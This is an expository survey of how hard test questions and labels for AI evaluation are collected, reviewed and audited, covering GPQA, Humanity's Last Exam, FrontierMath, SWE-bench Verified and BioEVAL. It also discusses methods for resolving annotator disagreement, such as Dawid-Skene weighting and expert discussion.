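The trials support collecting hard items to test models, but not to train them. Nangia and colleagues trained RoBERTa on the questions from each protocol and tested it on those from the other three. No protocol's questions were clearly better for training, though the datasets may have been too small to show a difference. In Parrish and colleagues' trial, training on the advised groups' data made models no more accurate on two outside test sets. It did improve results on some tests of a weakness the linguists had targeted, which is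 treating a statement as true because it shares many words with the text. That improvement was statistically clear only for a model that had already been trained on MNLI.

*On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) describes a larger trial that randomly assigned crowd workers to write questions with or without a model that tried to answer them. Writers in the model groups got feedback from the model rather than from experts. They saw its answer immediately and earned 15 cents for each question it got wrong. 741 people wrote questions, and the project cost about $50,000.

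The training sets were the same size and used the same passages, so that the models would differ only in the kind of question they had learned from. Compared with models trained on ordinary questions, models trained on questions written to fool a model usually did better on other questions of that kind but usually did worse on 12 varied datasets from elsewhere.

Keeping only the questions that fooled the model seems to have lowered the accuracy of models trained on them. A BERT model trained on those questions gave exactly the right answer to 47.5 per cent of the project's ordinary questions, compared with 62.4 per cent for a model trained on a random selection of questions from writers who were trying to fool BERT, and 68.6 per cent for one trained on ordinary questions. A dataset made up of one model's failures may contain too much of what that model found hard and too little of everything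 else.

Feedback from a model also seems to produce more disputed items. *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?* (2022) collected 4,340 questions, half of them written with a model in the loop. Five other people then answered each question, and the study checked it against two of their answers, picked at random. Both answers matched the writer's for 68.7 per cent of the ordinary questions and 62.7 per cent of those written against the model. A writer can learn from the model's feedback that it got the answer wrong, but not whether the question was fair, which an expert grader can judge.

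### Writers who check their own work

Justifications did little to improve the reading questions, but self-assessment by writers had better results in an earlier trial. In *Shepherding the Crowd Yields Better Work*, Dow, Kulkarni and colleagues (2012) asked crowd workers to review six products they owned and assigned them in rotation to three groups. One group received no assessment. In the second, workers filled in a checklist after each review, with statements such as "I compared this product to others". In the third, a researcher filled in the same checklist and added comments while the worker wrote the next review. Workers in both assessment groups could revise their reviews.

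The researcher scored every review from 1 to 9 without knowing which group it came from. After assessment began, the unrevised reviews averaged 6.35 with self-assessment, 6.01 with external assessment and 5.69 with none. Both assessment groups scored significantly higher than the group without assessment, but the difference between the two was not significant. Crowd workers later rated the same reviews, and their ratings did not differ significantly between any of the groups.

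Unequal dropout makes the averages hard to trust. In the group without assessment, 47 per cent of workers quit before finishing all six reviews, compared with 61 per cent in the external-assessment group and 78 per cent in the self-assessment group. After further exclusions for plagiarism and other reasons, the analysis covered only 20 of the 67 people who started in the self-assessment group. Dow and colleagues acknowledge that the prospect of assessment may have led weaker writers to quit.

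Changes over time are better evidence because they mostly compare people with themselves. Scores rose by about 0.25 points per review in the self-assessment group and stayed flat in the group without assessment. The external group's rise of 0.10 was not quite statistically significant. The self-assessors may have improved because they had a checklist of what to look for, whereas question writers could fill in a free-form justification with a stock sentence.

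Workers revised 56.5 per cent of their reviews after reading an expert's assessment and 24.8 per cent after assessing themselves. A copy editor who didn't know which version was which gave the revised reviews 5.87 on average and the originals 5.58. The improvement is small, but dropout can't explain it because the scores compare two versions of the same text.

Self-assessment took none of the expert's time, while the external assessor needed about 60 hours to judge the reviews from all three groups. A project could therefore give every writer a checklist and reserve the experts for work that is still doubtful afterwards. Someone other than the writer would still need to identify that work, because the self-assessors scored their own reviews 1.8 points higher than the expert did.

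## Peer review of written questions, and what later audits found

In the trials of expert feedback, question writers mostly applied the criticism to their next questions and left the criticised ones as they were. In peer review, other experts look for faults in each question, its author corrects that same question, and the project drops any that can't be fixed. Several well-known tests of AI models went through some form of peer review, but later audits still found many faulty questions in them.

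### The review cycle

Suppose a chemist writes the question "How many stereoisomers does 2,3-dibromobutane have?" and gives the answer as 4, when the correct answer is 3. Stereoisomers are molecules whose atoms are joined in the same order but arranged differently in space. The chemist reasons that two of the carbon atoms can each take two arrangements, which gives 2 × 2 = 4 combinations. But the molecule is symmetrical, so two of those combinations are the same molecule.

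In a full review cycle, a second expert first attempts the question without seeing the author's answer, and gets 3. The project then shows this expert the author's answer and reasoning, and the expert explains in writing where the count goes wrong. The author corrects the answer, or defends it if the expert made the mistake. Another expert then attempts the revised question, also without seeing the answer, because revisions can introduce new faults and the second expert has already seen the author's answer. The project then keeps the question, sends it back again or drops it.

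| Check | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| The author writes out the reasoning | Slips in calculation, missing steps | Assumptions the author doesn't notice |
| An expert attempts the question blind | A wrong answer key, a second defensible answer, missing information | Mistakes that the expert and the author share |
| The expert reads the answer and criticises it | Faulty reasoning, unclear wording | Mistakes with a convincing explanation |
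| Another expert attempts the revised question | Faults that came in with the revision | Mistakes that all three people share |
| Non-experts attempt it with a search engine | Questions that people can look up or guess | Wrong answer keys, which make a question look hard |

A reviewer who sees the proposed answer first has an easier job but catches fewer errors. Checking that 2 × 2 = 4 follows from the chemist's explanation takes a few seconds, but the explanation contains no hint of the symmetry. An expert who hasn't seen the answer has to count the molecules and may notice the symmetry. People also tend to defer to an answer they have been given. In the chess project, annotators shifted sharply towards the reference labels after seeing them.

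A rough calculation gives an idea of the possible difference. Suppose 10 per cent of four-option questions have a wrong key, and a blind expert picks the correct option 80 per cent of the time and otherwise picks one of the other three at random. The chance of hitting one particular wrong option is then 0.2 / 3, or about 0.067. When the expert's choice matches the key, the probability that the key is wrong is

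(0.1 × 0.067) / (0.1 × 0.067 + 0.9 × 0.8) ≈ 0.009

or about 1 per cent. If reviewers who see the answer object to half of the wrong keys and none of the right ones, about 5 per cent of the keys they accept are wrong.

Blind attempts create more work, though, because someone has to sort out the disagreements. In this example the expert disagrees with the key on 27 per cent of questions, and about two-thirds of those disagreements are the expert's own mistakes. The calculation also assumes that the expert and the author make unrelated mistakes. Many chemists who got the dibromobutane question wrong would also answer 4, so a match is weaker evidence that the key is right when a question has one tempting wrong answer.

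### Two experts and a revision

Rein, Hou and colleagues (2023) used almost the whole cycle to build GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The people who wrote and checked the questions had PhDs in the relevant field or were working towards one.

Each question's author supplied an answer and an explanation. An expert in the same field attempted the question and suggested improvements, the author revised it, and a second expert attempted the new version. Three non-experts, who were specialists in other fields, then tried it with unrestricted access to the web, spending more than half an hour on average. Authors earned bonuses when experts agreed with their answers and when non-experts answered incorrectly. An author who supplied a wrong answer would probably have lost bonus money, because the experts would not have chosen that answer.

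The experts chose the author's answer 65 per cent of the time and the non-experts 34 per cent. Some of the experts' disagreements were their own mistakes rather than errors in the key. After answering, experts saw the author's answer and explanation and commented on them, and Rein and colleagues used the comments to identify clear mistakes that the experts recognised in retrospect. Discounting these raised the experts' figure to 74 per cent. In the remaining 26 per cent, the key may have been wrong, the wording may have allowed another answer, or the expert may not have known enough about a narrow specialism.

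The project used the results to make three versions of the dataset. The full set has 546 questions. The main set has 448, leaving out questions that both experts got wrong or that all three non-experts got right. The Diamond subset has 198 questions and stricter requirements for agreement among experts and failure among non-experts.

In the earlier example, where 10 per cent of keys were wrong, agreement from only one of two experts still lowers the probability of a wrong key to about 4 per cent, so keeping such a question is less lax than it may seem. Agreement from both lowers it to less than 0.1 per cent. These figures again assume that mistakes are independent, and they would be higher for questions with a tempting wrong answer.

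### Reviews without a blind attempt

Other projects have replaced the blind attempt with reading, discussion or a check against sources.

| Project | Who reviews each question | Must reviewers attempt it blind? | What happens to disputed questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Two experts, then three non-experts | Yes | The author revises once, and the project selects by the results |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Graduate-level reviewers, then organisers and experts | No | Organisers and experts approve or reject |
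| GDPval | Several people in the occupation | No | The author revises |
| QuestBench | Two people in each of three rounds | No, they check a known answer | Back to the author, then removal |
| Leipzig workshop | Any of the other contributors | No, but they can | The author corrects or withdraws |

Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of 2,500 difficult academic questions assembled by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. According to *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), question writers first had to submit each question to leading language models, and the project rejected any that the models answered correctly. Several graduate-level reviewers then gave feedback, and organisers and expert reviewers decided whether to approve the question. After publication, the organisers invited the public to report errors.

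This review was much lighter than GPQA's. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, experts spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check its accuracy fully. The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes for the best questions. Authors therefore had a strong reason to write questions that models would get wrong, and reviewers had little time to find out why the models failed.

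OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) uses professional tasks, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan, rather than questions with short answers. People with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work, and each task went through an average of about five reviews. Reviewers considered whether the task resembled real work, whether another professional could do it from the materials supplied, and whether it was clear enough to grade. They couldn't certify a single correct brief because many different ones would be acceptable. Experts can still prefer different results after review has made sure they are judging the same task. When other experts later compared the work of models with that of people, without knowing which was which, they agreed with one another about 71 per cent of the time.

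*Teaching AI Through Benchmark Construction* (2026) describes QuestBench, a benchmark built in a course at Peking University. Eighty-five students wrote humanities and social science questions meant to be hard for AI systems that search the web, and 256 questions made the final set. In the first review round, two people independently checked the author's answer against authoritative sources and looked for other possible answers. Two people then tried out the grading rules on sample responses, and two more tested at least three search queries to see whether any led straight to the answer. If the reviewers disagreed, the question went back to its author, and the project removed it if the disagreement continued.

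Reviewers who check a question by looking for a source that confirms its reference answer can miss a fault in the question. One law question asks for the crime whose article number in China's Criminal Code matches that of a certain provision in the Civil Code. The reference answer is the crime's name before a 2024 amendment. A model that gave the amended name got zero, and *Teaching AI Through Benchmark Construction* treats this as a failure to track versions of the law. But the question, at least in translation, doesn't say which version it means. Reviewers who started from the old name could confirm it in an authoritative source, but a lawyer who hadn't seen the reference answer might well have looked up the current code and exposed the ambiguity.

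For half of the 256 questions, none of the project's four main baseline AI systems gave a correct answer. Some of these questions are no doubt very hard, but the scores alone don't distinguish them from questions with faults like this one.

### Mathematicians auditing one another

*Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) presents 100 research-level questions by 49 mathematicians, most of them written at a three-day workshop in Leipzig in May 2026. Each question needed a single, well-defined answer that was hard to guess. After an author entered a question and its answer, five AI models attempted the question. The author could continue only if at most three models answered correctly, and then had to write out a full solution.

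The solutions were meant to make authors think their questions through, and in several cases an author found a mistake while writing a solution and corrected the answer. Nobody graded the solutions or showed them to other contributors. Written justifications had done little to improve the crowd workers' reading questions, but the mathematicians were specialists whose names would appear on the result, and they weren't paid by the question.

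Contributors could then read all the questions, attempt them, and compare the models' answers and solutions. Their discussions led to corrections of minor errors and some major ones. After the workshop, an automated review flagged 16 possible mathematical issues. The organisers wrote to the authors, who revised 12 questions, mostly in small ways, and the project removed three. During further tests of AI models, authors corrected four more answers, three of which then matched an answer a model had given.

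So at least four wrong answers survived both the authors' written solutions and an audit by dozens of mathematicians. Stump and colleagues don't say how many people attempted each question, and when everyone can choose what to audit, some questions may get no careful reader. The broad range of subjects would have made this more likely, since a specialist in knot theory may not be able to check a question about matroids.

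Later results are some evidence that the remaining answers are correct. AI models had reached the author's answer on 98 of the 100 questions by June 2026, and on 99 by the end of September. When a model works out an unguessable answer without seeing it, the result checks that answer much as a blind review would. The evidence is weaker for the three answers that authors changed to match a model's, and for questions that turned out to have few plausible answers.

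### Re-checks of Humanity's Last Exam

In July 2025, FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI tools for research, audited the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. An AI system searched the scientific literature for evidence about each official answer, and independent experts also assessed the questions. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research directly contradicted about 30 per cent of the answers and supported about 50 per cent. For the remaining 20 per cent, the verdict depended on how one interpreted the question.

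One of FutureHouse's examples was a question asking for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002. The official answer was oganesson, an artificial element of which scientists have made only a handful of atoms. FutureHouse objected that oganesson is expected to be solid and more reactive than a noble gas should be. The AI models had failed to give the official answer, but an expert could reasonably reject it too.

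The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam then had experts re-examine a similar part of the dataset and found a disagreement rate of 18 per cent. When they relied on a single expert, the rate rose to 25 per cent, which is close to FutureHouse's figure. Much of the gap between the two audits' estimates therefore seems to come from how they handled objections raised by only one expert. As in the GPQA example, many disagreements are the reviewer's mistake, but discussion can also persuade a reviewer to accept a doubtful answer.

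The two audits also used different standards. FutureHouse looked for conflict with published research, a standard that could wrongly count against an author who knew from laboratory work that the literature was mistaken. Both audits covered only a few sciences, so neither gives an error rate for all 2,500 questions.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) re-examined the whole set in *HLE-Verified*. Outside experts judged each question, its answer and its reasoning separately, several AI models attempted each question eight times, and a team at Alibaba made the final decisions. Two independent groups of experts proposed repairs for faulty questions, and the Alibaba team chose between the proposals or combined them.

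| Result | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted without changes | 668 | 27% |
| Revised and accepted | 1,143 | 46% |
| Still uncertain | 689 | 28% |

The 73 per cent figure does not measure how many answers were wrong. A question could need revision because of a missing assumption, a false premise, an incomplete answer or a slip in mathematical notation. Others could be classed as uncertain because the experts disagreed or because nobody on the project had the right knowledge. The team repaired questions only in mathematics, computer science and some natural sciences, and was cautious about subjects in which answers are harder to check.

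Eight AI models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average after the revisions, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose original wording or answer was wrong. If both comparisons covered the same questions and the whole gain came from the faulty ones, roughly a quarter of the set was faulty. This rough inference is in the same range as the two earlier estimates.

Alibaba develops its own AI models, and Zhai and colleagues used attempts by models as evidence. Experts made the final decisions, but their revisions might favour answers that models tend to give, which would make the improvement in scores partly circular. Experts unconnected with the project could measure any such bias by answering a random sample of the revised questions blind.

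### Audits of mathematics, code and bioengineering

FrontierMath is a collection of difficult mathematics problems developed and run by Epoch AI, a research organisation. Expert mathematicians had reviewed the problems before Epoch used them. In May 2026, Epoch announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. A month later, after a human review, Stump and colleagues reported that Epoch had addressed errors in 42 per cent of the collection, revising 135 of the 350 problems and removing 12 more.

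This is perhaps the strongest evidence that peer review can miss a lot, because Epoch examined all the problems and had no obvious reason to exaggerate the faults in its own collection. Mathematics also leaves little room for differences of taste. But a problem with exactly one right answer can still be very hard to check if checking it means solving it again.

SWE-bench Verified tests whether AI models can repair real software. A model changes the code, and automated tests, which serve as the answer key, check whether the repair works. To create this version of the benchmark in 2024, OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 problems, with three reviewing each, and kept 500. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 problems and found that at least 59.4 per cent of those audited had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions.

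OpenAI had chosen those 138 problems because models often failed them. Tests that reject correct code cause failures, so flawed tests should be much more common in this group than elsewhere, and the 59.4 per cent is not a general error rate. The audit found about 82 flawed problems (0.594 × 138), so at least about 16 per cent of all 500 are flawed. If 10 per cent of the other 362 problems also had flawed tests, the overall rate would be about 24 per cent.

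The audit examined problems that models often fail, so it was also likely to miss tests that are too lenient. Models can pass a test that accepts broken code, which makes the problem less likely to be selected for the audit.

In *BioEVAL*, Ye, Chandran Suja and colleagues (2026) compared hard and easy questions directly. Twenty-two research groups contributed to the dataset, which began with 380 multiple-choice questions on bioengineering. The head of each group reviewed its questions, and a central team then checked them for clarity, duplicates and errors in the answer key. Most questions went through one or two rounds of revision.

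After testing 21 AI models, Ye and colleagues took the 20 questions that the fewest models had answered correctly and 20 that every model had answered correctly. They mixed the two sets and sent them to experts from 17 of the groups without revealing how the models had done. The experts voted to keep, revise or remove questions in their own field, and most questions received about five votes.

| Questions | Keep | Revise | Remove |
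|---|---|---|---|
| 20 that the fewest models answered correctly | 4 | 14 | 2 |
| 20 that all models answered correctly | 15 | 5 | 0 |

The difference between 16 and 5 questions needing a change is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0012). The experts often blamed ambiguous wording, unclear superlatives such as "least important", or more than one defensible answer. So, at least in this dataset, when nearly all AI models failed a question, that was a good sign the question was faulty.

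Five of the 20 easy questions (25 per cent) needed revision, although with so few questions the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 9 to 49 per cent. All 21 models had chosen the official answers to the easy questions, so those answers were probably right and the problem was more likely the wording. The project withheld the 21 questions that needed a change and recalculated the models' scores on the other 359, but it had not audited the 340 questions between the two extremes.

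The audit may also have been too lenient in places. If an expert sent back an answer without a comment, the project counted it as a vote to keep the question. The reviewers belonged to the groups that had built the dataset, and may have known who wrote which questions.

### Why errors survive

Checking a hard question properly can take as long as answering it, and few projects pay for that time. A reviewer with a few minutes can spot a missing unit or an unclear phrase, but not an error in a long derivation. The more specialised the question, the fewer people could find the mistake, even with enough time. Zhai and colleagues noted the kind of specialist needed to settle each of their 689 uncertain questions. In *BioEVAL*, some questions received only two votes because the experts abstained outside their own fields.

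Rewarding difficulty makes the problem worse because a question with a wrong answer key looks the same as a very hard one. GPQA limited this by also rewarding question writers when experts could answer their questions. A prize for questions that AI models get wrong has no such safeguard unless reviewers confirm that a competent person would reach the official answer.

Filtering for questions that models fail also concentrates errors. Let e be the share of submitted questions with a wrong key and p the share of sound questions that the models answer correctly. If the models never match a wrong key, the share of wrong keys among the questions that pass the filter is

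e / (e + (1 − e)(1 − p))

Suppose authors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong keys, and models can answer 80 per cent of the sound ones. The filter removes the 760 sound questions that models answer correctly and keeps the other 190, along with all 50 faulty ones. This raises the error rate from 5 to 21 per cent. If models can answer 95 per cent of the sound questions, only about 48 of those remain, and more than half of the remaining questions have wrong keys.

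Reviewers have to correct this. If they catch 60 per cent of the wrong keys and reject no sound questions, the final error rate is about 10 per cent with the weaker models and 30 per cent with the stronger ones. A review process that was adequate a few years ago may therefore no longer be, even if the writers and reviewers are just as careful.

The Leipzig project used a gentler filter, accepting questions that up to three of the five models had answered correctly. Of the final 100 questions, 59 had been answered correctly by at least one model. Those correct answers gave the organisers independent support for the answer keys, which they would have lost by rejecting every solved question. However, a dataset filtered this way becomes too easy sooner. By September 2026, the best models could solve 91 of the 100 questions in a single attempt.

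Projects can also use the models' failures to choose which questions to review. If a project can do only 40 careful checks, the *BioEVAL* results suggest that it will find far more faults among the questions that nearly every model fails than among those that every model answers. But this approach misses mistakes that the models share with the question's author. If the models also answer 4 to the question about dibromobutane, they get full marks and nobody checks it again. Correcting only the questions that models fail will therefore raise their scores, because it removes undeserved failures without removing undeserved successes.

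To find those mistakes and estimate an error rate for the whole dataset, a project has to have experts answer a random sample of questions blind. If they find that 12 of 100 answer keys are wrong, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the error rate is about 6 to 20 per cent. This estimate is imprecise, but it applies to the whole dataset, unlike the 59.4 per cent from SWE-bench Verified.

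## Votes, discussion and adjudication

The error estimates for part of Humanity's Last Exam depended partly on whether a single expert's objection was enough to count a question as disputed. Any project that collects several labels per item has to decide how to handle conflicts between them. It can count votes, give more weight to annotators who seem reliable, ask the annotators to discuss the item, or let a senior expert decide.

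| Method | What it costs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | More annotators per item | Fails when most annotators make the same mistake |
| Reliability weighting | Enough labels from each annotator to estimate their accuracy | Can mark down someone who is right when most are wrong |
| Discussion | Annotators' time, especially if they have to be online together | People may give way without a good reason |
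| Senior expert | An expert's time on each disputed item | Mistakes that the annotators share never reach the expert |

### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose three annotators choose between two labels, each is right 70 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

Three votes therefore raise accuracy from 70 to 78.4 per cent, and the same calculation for five votes gives 83.7 per cent.

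A label is less reliable when a third annotator has to break a tie than when the first two agree. For *SemEval-2026 Task 4* (2026), a competition on judging how similar stories are, the organisers estimated that each annotator was right 78 per cent of the time. They expected labels to be right almost 92 per cent of the time when two annotators agreed, but only 78 per cent of the time when a third settled a disagreement, because the two conflicting votes cancel out and the label depends on the third vote alone. Their overall estimate was 89 per cent, which they treat as an upper bound because it assumes that all items are equally hard and all annotators equally good.

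Majority voting lowers accuracy on items that most annotators get wrong. If each annotator is right 40 per cent of the time, a majority vote is right 35 per cent of the time with three annotators and 32 per cent with five.

Average accuracy can hide items that most annotators get wrong. Suppose annotators are right 70 per cent of the time overall, but all misread the same 20 per cent of items, perhaps because the rubric is misleading. They are then right 87.5 per cent of the time on the rest. Majority voting gives an overall accuracy of 76.6 per cent with three votes and 78.7 per cent with five, and adding more votes cannot raise it above 80 per cent.

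If every annotator misreads an item in the same way, their labels agree and nobody will think to discuss it. But often one or two annotators notice what the others missed, and a majority vote discards their labels. Exchanging reasons gives them a chance to point out what they noticed.

### Weighting annotators by reliability

A majority vote counts everyone equally, even if some annotators are much better than others. Suppose an annotator who is right 90 per cent of the time chooses A, and two who are each right 70 per cent of the time choose B. If A and B were equally likely to begin with, the probability that A is correct is

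(0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7) ≈ 0.62

so the project should side with the one against the two. To do this it needs to know how accurate each annotator is, which is difficult without an answer key. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, worked out a way to estimate accuracy from the conflicting labels themselves. Their application was patient records, where doctors' accounts of the same patient can differ. The method usually runs like this:

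1. Take the majority label for each item as a provisional answer.
2. Compare each annotator's labels with the provisional answers, and work out how often the annotator gives each label when each answer is correct.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability of each answer for every item, so that labels from accurate annotators count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until they stop changing.

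In step 3, the score for a possible answer is the share of all items with that answer, multiplied by each annotator's probability of giving the label they gave if that answer were correct. Dividing each score by the sum of the scores turns them into probabilities.

*The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) gives an example in which label 1 is correct for 20 per cent of items and label 2 for the other 80 per cent.

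| Annotator | Says 1 when 1 is correct | Says 1 when 2 is correct | Label for this item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 75% | 40% | 1 |
| Ben | 65% | 30% | 1 |
| Cara | 90% | 20% | 2 |

The score for label 1 is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975, and the score for label 2 is 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0768. Although two of the three annotators chose label 1, its probability is only 11 per cent. This is partly because label 1 is rare, but even if the two labels were equally common, its probability would be only 34 per cent.

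Separate rates for each label also let the method use biased annotators. If someone answers 1 far too often, their 1s carry little information, but their occasional 2s carry a lot. If someone answers 1 nine times out of ten regardless of the correct answer, their labels have no effect on the result.

The method assumes that annotators' mistakes are independent once the correct answer is fixed. Suppose Ann and Ben misread the same 20 of 100 items and get the rest right, while Cara gets all 100 right. The majority label is wrong on those 20 items, so step 2 estimates Ann's and Ben's accuracy at 100 per cent and Cara's at 80 per cent. The method then gives less weight to Cara, although only she understood those 20 items. *BA-DPO* (2026), which tries to remove annotators' biases from preference data, has a similar limit, because the data determine the biases only up to a common offset. It can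 detect that one annotator favours long answers more than another does, but not how far all of them overrate length.

Dawid and Skene's model also ignores differences in difficulty between items, so an annotator who gets harder items may look unreliable. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) compares it with GLAD, a simpler model that estimates one difficulty for each item and one ability for each annotator. GLAD is better suited to items of uneven difficulty, but it can't represent an annotator's bias towards a particular label.

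### Reliability weights for preference data

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply Dawid and Skene's method to comparisons of AI answers and call the result reliability-guided preference optimisation. They convert each judgement to "A is better", "B is better" or "tie", and use the repeated calculation to estimate the most probable true preference for each pair. They leave pairs whose most probable label is a tie out of training. An annotator's reliability score is the average of their accuracy on each of the three labels.

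The remaining pairs count for more in training if reliable annotators agree about them. Let p be the share of the total reliability, among annotators who took a side, that belongs to those who chose A. The consistency of the pair is

s = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which is 1 if everyone chose the same answer (a zero share contributes nothing) and 0 if the two sides are evenly matched. The training weight is ½(tanh(s/λ) + 1), where λ controls how steeply the weight rises with consistency. With λ set to 1, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88, and a pair that five equally reliable annotators split three to two gets 0.51. A close call therefore still has more than half the influence of a unanimous choice.

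Huang and colleagues trained two small language models on two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, using three training methods, each with and without the reliability step. The step improved 32 of the 36 benchmark results, 15 of them by a statistically significant amount. One method, direct preference optimisation, trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. With this method and MultiPref, the step raised a Llama model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, from 43.7 to 46.6 per cent.

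Some of that gain may come from removing unclear pairs rather than from knowing which annotators to trust. The reliability step raised the share of ties in MultiPref from 12 to 29 per cent, so the model learned from fewer pairs. When Huang and colleagues instead removed the pairs annotators were least confident about, the win rate reached 45.2 per cent, about half the gain from the reliability step. On AlpacaEval 2, another benchmark, this simpler filter achieved only about a fifth of the gain after adjustment for answer length.

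The benchmarks test the trained models, so they can't show directly whether the new labels are more accurate. Huang and colleagues say the reliability scores allow for difficulty, but their model has no term for it, so an annotator given many close calls could still lose weight. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so the researchers used each rating's position in the data as a stand-in for a person. This makes the reliability scores for that dataset hard to interpret.

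### Showing workers a counterargument

*MicroTalk* (Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues, 2016) tested whether crowd workers would correct their mistakes after reading someone else's reasons. Workers read a sentence and decided whether it implied that a person had lived in a certain place. The rules were not always obvious. For example, holding national office was enough to count as having lived in that country, but working in a place was not.

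In the full system, a worker answers a question and may have to explain the answer. If an earlier worker has argued for the opposite answer, the system shows the new worker that argument and lets them reconsider, but the two workers never talk to each other.

In an experiment by Drapeau and colleagues, 51 workers only answered the questions, while 116 also explained every answer and read a counterargument. Accuracy was 59 per cent in the first group and 71 per cent in the second. The second group had already reached 66 per cent before anyone reconsidered, so more than half of the difference may have come from having to explain an answer. The researchers couldn't rule out that weaker workers had dropped out. They had also picked the counterarguments from the most accurate workers in an earlier run, so ordinary arguments might have helped less.

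They then compared the full system with voting on 20 hard questions at equal cost, paying 5 cents for each answer, explanation or reconsideration. With a budget of up to $1.20 per question, the system reached 84 per cent accuracy. Majority voting reached 58 per cent and reliability-weighted voting 64 per cent, and hiring more than three or four voters barely helped. Workers took a median of 25 minutes to finish the questions with the full system, compared with 15 minutes when they only answered.

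The 20-point lead over weighted voting probably overstates the value of argument. The full system kept only workers who wrote relatively complex explanations, while the voting groups had no such filter. In addition, the correct answer to all 20 questions was yes, so the system's accuracy would have risen even if it had only made workers more likely to say yes.

### Arguing over several turns

A counterargument written in advance can't respond to a particular worker's reasoning. *Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2018) paired workers who disagreed and had them argue in a chat window. The workers had passed a test on the rules and practised telling good justifications from bad ones. They answered every question alone before the discussions began, and either worker could end a chat without reaching agreement.

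The main comparison used 23 questions about where people had lived, most of them from the earlier study. Accuracy rose by 16.7 percentage points among workers who discussed the questions and by 6.8 points among those who saw a single counterargument (p = 0.014). The samples were small, with three batches of 9, 16 and 13 workers for the discussions and 12 workers for the counterarguments.

Chen and colleagues also tried a word-association game with around seven to ten possible answers per question, too many for a worker to rebut in advance. Twelve workers improved from 66.7 to 98.8 per cent accuracy. The test had no comparison group, and the researchers had ensured that each question had one best answer. Workers also earned an extra 25 cents if they held the correct answer at the end of a discussion, which gave them a reason not to give in too easily.

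A discussion took a worker 225 seconds on average and paid 50 cents, compared with 14 seconds and 5 cents for reading a counterargument. At 5 cents per answer, a project could buy 20 more votes for the price of one discussion between two people. The extra votes would achieve very little on questions like these, where voting stops improving at about 65 per cent, but they might be the better purchase on easier questions. Chen and colleagues recommend discussion for difficult test sets and high-stakes decisions, and suggest that projects collecting training data may do better with a larger number of noisy labels.

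Discussion didn't clearly make workers better at later questions. When workers answered new questions alone about where people had lived, those who had taken part in discussions scored 73.9 per cent and those who had seen no arguments scored 66.7 per cent, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Specialists who discuss until they agree

Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) made a similar comparison among medical experts in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*. Three retina specialists independently graded photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness, on a five-level scale from no disease to the most advanced form. They then discussed every image on which they had differed until all three agreed.

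The specialists agreed by consensus that 210 of the 1,813 gradable images showed moderate or worse disease. Each specialist had caught between 74 and 82 per cent of these cases alone. A majority vote of their original grades would have caught 88.1 per cent and missed 25 cases. A majority vote of three general ophthalmologists caught 83.8 per cent.

The final grade differed from the specialists' own majority on 113 images, and it was more severe on 97 of them. This makes sense because one person can spot a tiny bulge in a blood vessel and show it to the others. Missed bulges were also the most common reason the ophthalmologists' majority differed from the consensus. Another reason was marks from dust or the camera lens, which can look like disease.

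These figures measure the specialists' votes against a consensus that the same specialists reached, and which is assumed to be correct. During the discussions they also agreed on more precise boundaries between the grades, so some of the changes reflect a new definition rather than an overlooked sign of disease. They discussed only the images they had disagreed on, so any mistake that all three shared remained. A separate panel of specialists could have tested how much of the consensus was specific to this group.

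Krause and colleagues reserved this expensive process for the data where it mattered most. They used 3,737 images with consensus grades to choose their AI model's settings and about 1.7 million images with ordinary grades to train it.

### Letting a senior expert decide

A single expert costs less than a panel. If two annotators are each right 70 per cent of the time and make independent mistakes, they will both be right on 49 per cent of items, both be wrong on 9 per cent and disagree on 42 per cent. With an expert who settles the disagreements correctly 90 per cent of the time, the final accuracy is

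0.49 + 0.42 × 0.9 = 0.868

This is better than five votes and takes an average of only 2.42 judgements per item. But if the expert is no better than the annotators, accuracy falls to 78.4 per cent, the same as for a vote of three. Disputed items also tend to be difficult, so an expert who is right 90 per cent of the time overall may do worse on them.

The expert never sees the 9 per cent of items on which both annotators made the same mistake. To find some of these, a project can also send the expert a random sample of agreed items, without revealing the annotators' labels. The project also needs to check the expert's decisions. If it treats them all as correct, it will count every difference as an annotator's mistake and never discover the expert's own.

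### When discussion produces conformity

Discussion can improve on a majority vote only if the minority sometimes wins, because otherwise the group ends up with the label a vote would have given, at greater expense. The minority also has to win more often when it is right than when it is wrong. The retina specialists overturned their own majority many times, so they weren't simply deferring to the larger side.

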